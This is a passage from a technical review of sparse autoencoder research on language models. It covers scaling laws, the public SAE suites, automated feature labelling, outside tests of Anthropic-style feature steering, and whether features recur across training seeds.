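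OpenAI's team also tested whether TopK prevents shrinkage. They froze the decoder and the choice of active features, then searched for the feature strengths that gave the best reconstruction. These were higher on average than the encoder's strengths for ReLU SAEs, but not for TopK SAEs.

The scaling laws describe how the reconstruction error falls as the SAE grows. The error here is the share of the variance in the activations that the SAE fails to capture. If C is the computing power spent on the SAE, as a fraction of what OpenAI spent on pretraining GPT-4, the best error is about

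0.09 + 0.056 · C^(−0.084)

Ten times as much computing power cuts the second term by about 18%, but the 0.09 remains no matter how much is used. Gao and colleagues had not expected this limit. They suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure or plain noise.

A second law gives the error of a fully trained SAE with n features, k of them active:

exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

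With 32 active features, the formula gives an error of 0.51 for a dictionary of 16,384 features and 0.42 for one of 131,072. The second term, 0.20, doesn't depend on dictionary size, so only more active features can reduce it. Larger dictionaries also need more training text. For GPT-4, ten times as many features took about 4.5 times as many tokens. Within the GPT-4 family, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, so a dictionary that works well for a small open model may be much too small for a model like Sonnet.

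Since a low error doesn't make features meaningful, the team also checked the features directly. For each of 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising sentiment or a language, they looked for the single feature that best predicted the answer. These features predicted the answers clearly better than the best individual entries of the residual stream. This supports Anthropic's preference for features over single units, although a dictionary offers many more candidates to choose from. In GPT-2 Small, removing one feature also affected the output much more narrowly than removing one entry of the residual stream. But the paper lists a serious limitation, which is that when the team looked at random activations of the features, and not just the strongest, a large fraction were not yet adequately monosemantic, especially in GPT-4.

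OpenAI released its code and a set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small. For the GPT-4 SAE, it released only a viewer, so outsiders can read text that activates a feature but cannot run the feature on their own text. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an SAE with 2.1 million features that OpenAI later trained on GPT-4o, using 136 billion tokens.

### The public suites

Google DeepMind released the first large set of SAEs for modern open models. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained JumpReLU SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and on three layers of the 27B model. The release contains over 400 SAEs, or more than 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity (L0), and over 30 million features, many of which probably overlap. Training took more than a fifth of the computing power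 used to train GPT-3, and the saved activations filled about 20 pebibytes of disk.

A group at Fudan University showed that academics could do something similar. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 SAEs and transcoders on Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Ronge and colleagues later used to test Anthropic's claims. They generated activations as needed instead of storing them, which makes it possible to train an SAE for a model this size on one GPU. They trained with TopK, then replaced it with a threshold set so that k features fire on average. As at Anthropic, a larger dictionary produced narrower features. One feature in the 128K-feature dictionary fired only on Brexit, while its closest match in the 32K version responded to historical movements in general.

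Google's second suite, announced in December 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025), covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion weights. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) added a version of every SAE for the chat models, which are fine-tuned on conversations. They also added a penalty that eliminated features firing on over 10% of tokens. Google DeepMind had already deprioritised basic research on SAEs when the suite was released.

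The newest sparse autoencoder suites in 2026 came from China. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), by the Qwen team at Alibaba, covers seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Two of these are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights on each token. He, Wang and colleagues trained another set on the chat versions of Qwen3, described in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). When they published the paper in June, they promised to release the weights "in the coming months".

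| Suite | Models | Layers | Features per dictionary | Training data | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | GPT-4 | One | Up to 16 million | 40 billion tokens for the largest | Feature viewer |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | All | 16K to 1 million | 4 to 16 billion tokens | Weights |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 27B | Three | 131K | 8 billion tokens | Weights |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | All | 32K and 128K | SlimPajama, a public text collection | Weights and code |
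| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | All | 16K and 256K, up to 1 million at four layers | Text like Gemma 3's own, plus chats | Weights |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven models, 1.7B to 35B | All | 32K to 128K | Alibaba's in-house text | Weights |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, part of 8B | All in the smaller two | 16K and 65K for the 1.7B model | About 9 billion tokens | Weights promised |

EleutherAI, the group behind Pythia, has also released SAEs for Llama models, along with sparsify, a library for training new ones. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) trained SAEs for two small Qwen3 models using sparsify's default settings and a text collection that EleutherAI had prepared. The only tuning for the particular model was the choice of layers. So an outside group can train its own SAEs when no suite has been released, at least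 for small models.

### How much performance the reconstructions lose

When a reconstruction replaces the real activations, the apparent loss of performance depends heavily on how it is measured. With OpenAI's largest SAE in place, which has 16 million features, GPT-4 keeps 98.2% of its performance relative to a baseline that sets that layer's residual stream to zero. This baseline is easy to beat, like the one Anthropic used in 2023. Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate how much pretraining compute a model would need to predict text as well as GPT-4 does with the SAE in place, and found that it was 10% of GPT-4's.

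The figures for open models look milder, but nobody has converted them to the same scale. When He and colleagues inserted an SAE with 128K features halfway through Llama 3.1 8B, the loss rose by 0.162, equivalent to an increase of about 18% in perplexity. The same SAE raised the loss by only 0.090 when they tested it in the chat version of the model on ordinary conversations. The researchers thought the conversations might be less sensitive to errors. Lieberum and colleagues likewise found that SAEs trained on a base Gemma model worked almost as well on the chat model as SAEs trained on the chat model itself.

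In Gemma 2, replacing the residual stream with an SAE's reconstruction harmed the model's predictions more than replacing an MLP or attention output, probably because all later layers depend on the residual stream. Of the text collections that Lieberum and colleagues tried, the SAEs did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on the proceedings of the European Parliament in many languages. They suspected that this was because the training text was mostly English. This weakness could affect attempts to test Anthropic's report of features that work across languages.

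Because the weights are public, others can check such figures. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured 44 released SAEs on Wikipedia text. Two of them were Gemma Scope SAEs with 16K features at layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B. The one with 38 active features per token left 23% of the variance unexplained, and the one with 76 left 19%. Anthropic had reported at most 35% unexplained for Sonnet, but with a different model, layer and text, so the comparison is weak evidence of which SAEs are better.

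### Automated interpretation

No one can label 30 million features by hand, so language models write most of the labels. Cunningham et al. had scored each label by how well a model could use it to predict how strongly the feature fired, and the later suites used variants that took less compute. McDougall et al. gave a model the label and a shuffled set of passages and asked it which ones made the feature fire. He et al. had GPT-4o rate, from 1 to 5, the consistency of the 20 passages that activated each feature most strongly.

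The scores do carry some information. In Llama Scope, people who checked a subset of the features by hand agreed with GPT-4o that about 10% had no discernible pattern. In Gemma Scope 2, features that fire less often scored somewhat higher. Gated, TopK and JumpReLU features on Gemma 2 9B differed little in either human ratings or automated scores. So the newer designs improved reconstruction without making a typical feature noticeably easier to understand.

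A wrong description can still score well. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" scores well, even though the feature doesn't fire on most uses of the word. If the test combines passages where the feature fires with random passages, few of the random ones will contain "stop", so the mistake rarely shows up. Such a test is better at detecting descriptions that are too narrow than ones that are too broad. The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific. The Llama Scope ratings also leave out weak activations, which Anthropic's human rater had deliberately included.

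OpenAI's team tried a stricter test on GPT-2 Small. They described each feature by simple patterns of tokens, calculated how strongly it would activate if its description were complete, and ran the model on the calculated values. In the best case, the model predicted text better than a table of which token usually follows which, but it lost most of what the SAE's reconstruction had preserved. The token patterns are crude and better descriptions would recover more, but the result shows that labeling the features in a dictionary can leave much of the model's behavior unexplained. After Google's Gemini model explained a feature that Google DeepMind's team had thought uninterpretable, the team judged automated interpretation useful but warned that it may introduce systematic biases.

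### What anyone can check without training

SAELens is a free Python library that loads published SAEs. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* page, where anyone can download the SAEs for one of the Gemma 3 chat models, shows how to load them in a few lines of code. A user can then run any text through the model and see which features fire and how strongly. With a little more code, the user can delete a feature or insert a reconstruction and see how the predictions change. Outsiders can use these tools to re-run Google's results, but they cannot do the same for Sonnet's. The tools would also be enough to repeat Anthropic's tests of the Arabic feature on a candidate feature in an open model.

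Neuronpedia requires no code. Its page for each feature shows the label and the passages where the feature fires most strongly, and the site also has an interface for attribution graphs. It's a good place to find candidate features, but the labels need checking. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) report in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that when Neuronpedia added a model trained only on Python, its usual labelling method returned unhelpful descriptions like "snippets of code". A method written for Python gave the same features more specific labels, such as "for loop and its iterable", so a vague label on the site may be the fault of the labelling method rather than the feature.

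SAELens now also includes SynthSAEBench, a set of 16,000 artificial features that lets researchers score SAE designs against a known answer, much as Sharkey and colleagues did in 2022. A good score doesn't show that a real model's activations are structured like the artificial data.

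## Can outsiders steer a model with its features as Anthropic did?

Anthropic steered Claude mainly to check its feature labels, but it also hoped that steering could make models safer. That use is more demanding because a feature can push the text in the right direction and still be a poor way to control the model if it makes the rest of the answer worse.

### Anthropic's demonstrations on Claude

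Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet by holding one feature, on every token, at a multiple of its maximum strength on the SAE's training data. When they held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. They held two other features at five times their maximums. With a feature for transit infrastructure, Claude suggested walking across a bridge to reach a grocery store down the street, instead of just walking there. With a feature for addition, Claude said that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 3 and that the function adds its inputs.

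Holding the code-error feature at minus five times its maximum made Claude ignore a bug and give the output the correct program would have produced. With a slightly different prompt, Claude rewrote the program without the bug, though the team warned that this result depended on the details of the prompt.

These effects usually required strengths that the features never reach on ordinary text. The team suspected this was because related features normally fire together, so one feature on its own has to be exaggerated. They mostly tried values between −10 and 10 times a feature's maximum. At around 100 times, the model typically broke down, for example by repeating one token forever.

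In the same week of May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to the steered model for 24 hours. When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, called the intervention "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations and contrasted it with prompting and fine-tuning.

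Templeton and colleagues made one small comparison between features and a simpler method, which builds a steering vector by subtracting the average activation on one or two texts without a concept from the average on one or two texts with it. They tried it in seven cases where a feature had already steered the model successfully, a choice that favored the features. The simpler vectors worked about as well in two cases and failed in five. The team left a rigorous comparison to others and expected that simpler methods might do as well or better with more examples.

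### The social bias study

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured the effects of steering instead of presenting selected conversations. The researchers steered 29 of Sonnet's features related to social bias and politics, each at nine strengths between −20 and 20. The model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, stayed close to normal between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range. The researchers were surprised that the same range held for all 29 features.

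Within the range, steering changed the model's answers, but sometimes on topics it wasn't meant to affect. Moving a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. It also raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, more than the 3.9% increase from a feature about immigration itself. Two features, for neutrality and for considering multiple perspectives, reduced bias scores in all nine categories tested.

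Five months after the demo, Anthropic concluded that one can't always predict what steering a feature will do from the text on which it fires, and that steering may not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes. In a limited trial, steering and prompting had comparable effects both on and off target. Anthropic's own measurements therefore no longer supported describing steering as "surgical".

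### Setting a feature and multiplying it

"Steering" refers to several calculations, and a strength of 5 means something different in each. Let x be the activation on one token, f the feature's current strength and d its direction.

Templeton and colleagues set the feature to a fixed value α. They split x into the SAE's reconstruction and the error it leaves, replaced f with α in the reconstruction and added the error back. All the other features cancel out, which leaves

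x′ = x + (α − f) · d

The SAE fails to reconstruct a good part of the activation, and discarding this error would damage the model for reasons unrelated to the feature.

The second rule multiplies the current strength by a number m:

x′ = x + (m − 1) · f · d

If f is zero, the second rule does nothing, however large m is. A third rule adds a constant: x′ = x + α · d. Anthropic's bias study describes its steering this way and leaves multiplication to future work.

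Suppose a feature's maximum on the training data is 8, and each rule uses a factor of 5:

| Current strength | Set to 5 × the maximum | Multiply by 5 | Add 5 × the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (silent) | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 40 | 10 | 42 |
| 8 (maximum) | 40 | 40 | 48 |

Setting a feature's activation and multiplying it give the same result only when the feature is already at its maximum. On a token where the feature is inactive, setting it creates a strong signal for a concept that the text doesn't contain. Golden Gate Claude depended on this, because a question about spending $10 activates the bridge feature little or not at all, so multiplying that activation would have little or no effect.

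### The coffee features of Llama

Ronge and colleagues made the most direct attempt to repeat the Sonnet results. They used Llama 3.1 8B and the Llama Scope dictionaries, which have about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. They chose a layer 18 feature automatically labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" in place of the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

The feature fired on "coffee" and "espresso" and more weakly on related words, but missed some, such as "portafilter" and "crema". It also fired on German and Japanese translations of the same passage. The researchers wrote 16 sentences at four levels of relevance to coffee, following Anthropic's rating scale, and the feature's activation rose with each level. Steering worked in both directions. The unsteered model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but at a strength of 2 it wrote about coffee. At −2, it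 no longer named coffee as the Brazilian crop that is part of a Swedish breakfast.

Steering with more abstract features also worked. A feature for regret and sadness turned "The best thing that ever happened to me was" into a story about going blind, and one for lists turned a description of photosynthesis into a list of pigments.

The paper's main text describes the multiplying rule, but its list of settings says the strength multiplies the feature's direction, which suggests addition. Addition fits the results more easily, because "My favorite drink is" doesn't mention coffee. Multiplication could have worked only through tokens where the feature was already active, such as the marker that opens every text, where this feature does fire. Under either rule, the strengths are not multiples of the feature's maximum, so a strength of 2 in this study can't be compared with a strength of 5 in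 Anthropic's.

Other features did not match their labels. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", fired on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers lowered it and asked the model to continue a sentence about a funeral, it wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature in layer 18, labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, also fired on a photographer's exposure settings, and lowering it removed the word "exposure" from a text about cameras. Another, labelled "Morocco", fired on "morsel" and "morals". Raising it changed the answer to a question about a North African country from Algeria to Morocco, but also filled an account of someone's day with the word "morning".

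In all three cases, steering affected much the same words that activated the feature, so the evidence counts more against the labels, which a language model wrote, than against steering. It also counts against the broader claim that features correspond to human concepts, because a run of letters is not a concept. The coffin feature is a weaker counterexample than the other two because it sits near the end of the network, and Anthropic made its claims about a middle layer. Ronge and colleagues found that steering worked best in middle layers, produced chaotic output in early ones and had little effect in late ones.

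### Sensitivity to layer, strength and context

Three features in different layers had the identical label "references to coffee". The researchers tried each on "My favorite drink is" at strengths of 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50:

| Layer | Lowest strength at which coffee appeared | Lowest strength that produced gibberish |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 19 | 5 | 30 |
| 29 | 10 | 50 |

Part of this pattern may arise because activations are longer in later layers. Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, measured activations in the chat version of the same model and found that their length roughly equals the layer number. A push of 5 is therefore nearly as long as the activation in layer 6 but only about a sixth as long in layer 29. If the strengths multiply directions of length one, all three features began to work at about a quarter to a third of the activation's length. Expressing strengths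 relative to that length would make layers easier to compare.

It would not remove the differences within a layer. Of five coffee-related features in layer 18, three produced coffee at a strength of 2 and a fourth at 5. The fifth, labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", produced water at 5 and wine at 10. This feature also depended heavily on context, firing after "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink was poison, but not on the word "coffee" alone.

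Small changes in steering strength could also change the subject. A feature for the health effects of coffee produced coffee at strength 5 but hot tea at 6. A tennis feature changed the model's favorite sport from baseball to soccer at strength 1, and to tennis only at 2. A pigeon feature, however, produced the American robin at every strength tried.

Some of these detours may be due to chance. Each output is a single 70-token continuation, and the paper includes two different unsteered continuations of "My favorite drink is", one about recipes for mojitos and the other about memories of drinking them. A switch from baseball to soccer at a very low steering strength could be the same kind of variation. Repeating each prompt with many random seeds would show whether steering caused the detours.

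Ronge and colleagues say that they chose their examples and lacked the resources for a representative sample. They argue that even a few easily found failures should worry anyone who wants to rely on steering for safety. That is reasonable, and the failures show that a plausible label doesn't guarantee that a feature will steer the model as expected. But they don't show how common such failures are. Anthropic's first demonstrations don't show this either, because the team selected features that worked.

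### AxBench and the replies to it

A benchmark can supply the missing averages. In *AxBench* (2025), Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues compared ways of steering Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using the Gemma Scope dictionaries for the SAE method. The steered model answers ordinary instructions, and GPT-4o mini gives each answer a mark of 0, 1 or 2 for including the target concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks:

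score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. The score is zero if any mark is zero, so a fluent and helpful answer that never mentions the concept scores zero.

In Louapre's summary of the results, SAE steering averaged about 0.2 and prompting about 0.9. The lowest score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.2 means that about 80% or more of the steered answers got zero on at least one of the three marks. Fine-tuning also did far better than SAE steering.

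*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) argued that this result understated how well the method works. AxBench had relied on automatic labels from Neuronpedia and used the same strength for all features. Jørgensen and Hansen compared features with the tags, such as "baseball", that users had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. They kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum, tuned the strength for each feature separately, and tested it on instructions they had not used for tuning.

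Steering Gemma 2 9B with these features came close to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of extra weights, on several of the forums. It still trailed prompting. Steering scored nearly as well as prompting on including the concept, so most of its remaining disadvantage came from fluency and following instructions. When Jørgensen and Hansen used 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels, steering scored about as poorly as in AxBench.

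The improved scores therefore apply to selected features, and the random sample is still the better guide to a typical feature. However, the selection results give some support to Anthropic's reasoning. Removing Jørgensen and Hansen's filter for features with a strong effect on the output made only a modest difference. Features that closely matched a tag in the model's input usually also pushed its output toward that subject. The AxBench judge also made mistakes, sometimes giving a concept score of zero to text that plainly contained the concept.

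### Rebuilding Golden Gate Claude

In November 2025, Louapre published the Eiffel Tower Llama, to Louapre's knowledge the first public reproduction of Golden Gate Claude. Louapre used the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and a public SAE. A search of the SAE's labels turned up one clear Eiffel Tower feature in layer 15.

The useful range of strengths was narrow and depended on the question. When asked who it was, the model said it was a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and produced repetitive gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it mentioned the tower at 11 but not at 8. Across 50 prompts, the best compromise was a strength of about twice the feature's maximum on its training data, or about half the length of a typical activation in that layer.

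Louapre then compared the steered model with an unsteered one told to mention the Eiffel Tower in every answer. The steered model scored 0.44 and the prompted one 1.67 on 400 instructions, using AxBench's three marks and a different model as judge. Setting the feature to a fixed value worked better than adding a constant, whereas AxBench had found the opposite on Gemma. Discouraging repeated words improved fluency. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features at once helped only slightly.

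Strengths of five to ten times the feature's maximum, which Anthropic used, almost always produced gibberish in Llama, and Louapre could not explain why they didn't in Sonnet. Multiples of the maximum may not be comparable between the models. The Llama feature's maximum was 4.77, about a third of the activation's length, so steering at ten times the maximum would add a vector about three times as long as the activation. If the bridge feature's maximum was a much smaller share of the length of Sonnet's activations, the same multiple would have changed them proportionally less. Anthropic has not published the figures needed to check this.

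The remake was recognisable but clumsy. When a writer for AI Weirdness asked about its physical form, its answer was a description of a tower about 50 meters tall (the real one is more than 300 meters tall), followed by a statement that it was not there to discuss its own design.

### The cost in accuracy

Steering that makes a model mention the right subject may also make it worse at other tasks. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in models steered with Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire. A user describes a behavior, and the tool generates texts with and without it, finds features that distinguish them, and chooses strengths for several features at once. The researchers requested 14 behaviors, such as being funny, concise or misleading, while Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights answered 171 MMLU questions. GPT-4o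 mini rated how well the answers showed the requested behavior and how coherent they were, with 5 as the top mark.

| | No instruction | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B: behavior | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| 8B: coherence | 4.57 | 4.62 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| 8B: correct answers | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| 70B: behavior | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| 70B: coherence | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
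| 70B: correct answers | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

Auto Steer changed behavior more than prompting did, which the other comparisons don't show. But it lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points in the smaller model and about 13 in the larger one, compared with prompting. The loss varied greatly with the request. The smaller model still answered 60.8% of the questions correctly when steered to be concise, but only 24.7% when steered to be educational, about what guessing would achieve with four options. Part of such a drop reflects garbled output, because the researchers counted answers without a readable choice as wrong.

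Sprejer and colleagues see a fundamental trade-off between control and capability. Their figures cover only the features and strengths that one tool picks, so they don't establish a trade-off for every form of steering. They also don't contradict Anthropic's safe range on MMLU, which applied to single features in a different model. Ronge and colleagues had pointed out that steering a feature can leave MMLU scores intact simply because it has very little effect. A fair test would plot accuracy against the change in behavior for each feature, and compare steering with prompting at equal changes in behavior.

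On open models, steering with some SAE features changes the output in the way their activating text suggests, even on prompts that don't mention the concept. This is good evidence that those features have a causal role in the model. But claims of precise or reliable control have not held up, and prompting gave better overall results in every outside comparison described here. Jørgensen and Hansen note that prompting is a hard standard to meet, since chat models are trained to follow instructions. They still call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it unsuited to products, but they recommend it to researchers for testing whether a feature's label is right.

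## Do two training runs find the same features?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts training from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. If features are parts of the language model itself, SAEs trained with different seeds should learn mostly the same features. If they don't, a researcher who fails to find one of Anthropic's features may have failed only because their SAE started from different weights.

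### Anthropic's comparison of two models

Bricken and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds. They trained a dictionary of 4,096 features on each and recorded every feature's strength on the same sample of tokens. For each feature in one dictionary, they took its highest correlation with any feature in the other. The median was 0.72, and the same calculation for neurons gave 0.46.

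Features therefore recurred better than neurons, although the comparison is slightly biased in their favor. Each feature had 4,096 possible matches and each neuron only 512, so a feature was more likely to have a high correlation by chance. Several features could also share a best match, in which case the second dictionary has fewer counterparts than one would infer from the median.

Activation correlation also doesn't measure a feature's effect on the output. Anthropic's team checked this by listing how much each feature raises or lowers the score of every token in the vocabulary and correlating the lists. One pair of features had an activation correlation of 0.98 but a negative output correlation. Both fire on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS One in citations, and strongly promote only the full stop, which follows it. Their effects on all the other tokens are small and look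 like noise, but there are so many of them that they determine the correlation. The Arabic features in the two models had a milder version of the same problem, with correlations of 0.91 for activation and 0.23 for output.

The team multiplied each feature's strength on a token by its effect on the token that actually came next, to give less weight to the noise. With this weighting, features that fired together mostly helped with the same predictions. This supports activation correlation as a measure for one-layer models. In a deeper model, later layers can change a feature's effect, so the same shortcut would not work.

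Both the transformer and the SAE had changed, so the comparison could not show why some features did not match. Either the two models had learned different features, or the two SAEs had divided similar activations differently.

### Changing only the SAE's seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) removed that ambiguity by keeping the language model fixed. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the random seed differed.

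Paulo and Belrose compared the features' directions instead of their activations, using cosine similarity, which is 0 for directions at right angles. They used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the features of the two SAEs one-to-one so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They did this once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same counterpart with a similarity of at least 0.7.

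One-to-one pairing is stricter than taking the nearest match. Suppose features A and B in one SAE have similarities of 0.95 and 0.8 with feature P in the other, and 0.2 and 0.1 with feature Q. The nearest match for both A and B is P. Under one-to-one pairing, A is paired with P and B with Q, so B's similarity drops to 0.1. The choice made little difference because most features did not share a nearest match.

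Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on Pythia and found that only 42% of the features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, the share was 30%. They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, and about 35% of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features were easy to interpret, so a good label doesn't imply that a second run would find the feature. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in a second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10.

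The overlap fell with larger dictionaries and more active features per token, and rose with longer training. ReLU and gated SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had found over 90% of features in common. For the newer designs that reconstruct activations better, the features they learn thus seem to depend more on the seed.

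### A more optimistic measurement

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reached a more favorable conclusion. They also paired features one to one, then averaged the similarity over all n pairs:

consistency = (1/n) · (sum of |cosine similarity| over the matched pairs)

TopK SAEs with 16,384 features, trained on Pythia-160M's residual stream, scored about 0.80. This is the average similarity between paired features, not the share of features that recurred. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass a threshold of 0.7. The team chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency for each design, so 0.80 is what tuning can achieve.

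Their features matched well overall, with about 83% of pairs having a similarity above 0.58. Pairs with similar directions also had similar labels. GPT rated the similarity of their labels at 8.3 out of 10, compared with 1.7 for pairs with the least similar directions. Features that fired more often were more consistent between runs. The most frequent features had an average similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.51 for features that fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens.

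Song and colleagues also found TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU SAEs, but their ReLU SAE had many features that almost never fired, which lowers its average consistency over the whole dictionary. Paulo and Belrose had found ReLU SAEs more consistent, as did a later, larger study of GPT-2 Small.

### Unstable features in stable subspaces

In that study, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer, so they could estimate how often each feature comes back. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a direction with a similarity of 0.7 or more, and unstable if at most 5% did. Most features were near one end or the other, and the average feature came back in about 75% of runs. The team also compared SAE designs, all with 16,384 features:

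| SAE design | Active features per token | Variance captured | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

ReLU SAEs had the most stable features but reconstructed activations worst. The JumpReLU SAE captured as much variance as the TopK SAE with 80 active features, and its features were more stable, so better reconstruction doesn't always come with the same loss of stability.

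Unstable features fired less than half as often as stable ones, and more of them responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Deleting unstable features also harmed the model's predictions less, even when the researchers deleted four of them for every stable one to allow for the difference in frequency. These effects are averages, though, and a feature for a rare kind of dangerous request could have little effect on average and still be the one a safety researcher needs.

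The unstable features changed from run to run, but the region of activation space they occupied stayed much the same. In three dimensions, for example, one SAE might use the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). Both sets consist of perpendicular unit vectors and span the whole space. Yet no direction in one set has a similarity above 0.67 with any in the other, so no features would count as shared at a threshold of 0.7.

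Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had unrestricted directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, too, the main directions among one run's unstable features accounted well for the unstable features of other runs. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove every unstable feature arises this way.

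### Does more data help?

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable share fell early in training and levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. This was only slightly below the 9.8% they found with the usual 1 billion.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (October 2026) studied how much data an SAE needs before its features settle. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens, keeping the number of optimisation steps fixed, and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For Gemma 2 2B, they reported how often matching features by encoder and by decoder gave the same counterpart, and how often the matches met Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule, which also requires a similarity of 0.7. One of the designs they tested was BatchTopK, a version of TopK that limits the number of active features across a batch of tokens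 instead of on each token.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same counterpart | BatchTopK: shared | ReLU: same counterpart | ReLU: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, when only 17% of the BatchTopK features were shared. A good reconstruction score is therefore no evidence that the individual features have settled.

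The figures may overstate how well a run with a new seed would reproduce the features. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the feature has the same number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless both SAEs had started from the same random weights. The study also doesn't show how well two SAEs trained on 500 million tokens would match each other, so it doesn't establish how close 29% is to the best possible result.

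### Feature splitting

Even with the same seed, the features found depend on the dictionary size the researcher chooses. A larger dictionary splits features into narrower ones, as it did in Claude 3 Sonnet. In Anthropic's one-layer model, a dictionary of 512 features had one for base64 text. The dictionary of 4,096 had three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Larger dictionaries had many more base64 features.

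Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries summarise groups of these features. If so, splitting is harmless, because dictionaries of different sizes describe the same features at different levels of detail. But the researchers also noticed that features did not always divide neatly as the dictionary grew. Some merged with others, which is harder to reconcile with the conjecture.

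### Feature absorption

Sometimes a general feature stops firing on certain inputs and a narrower one fires in its place. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) called this "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption*. They found it by asking Gemma 2 2B for the first letters of words and looking for the Gemma Scope features that carry this information. One feature seemed to mean "starts with S". It fired on most words that begin with S but not on "short", although the model can spell that word. A feature for the word "short" fired instead.

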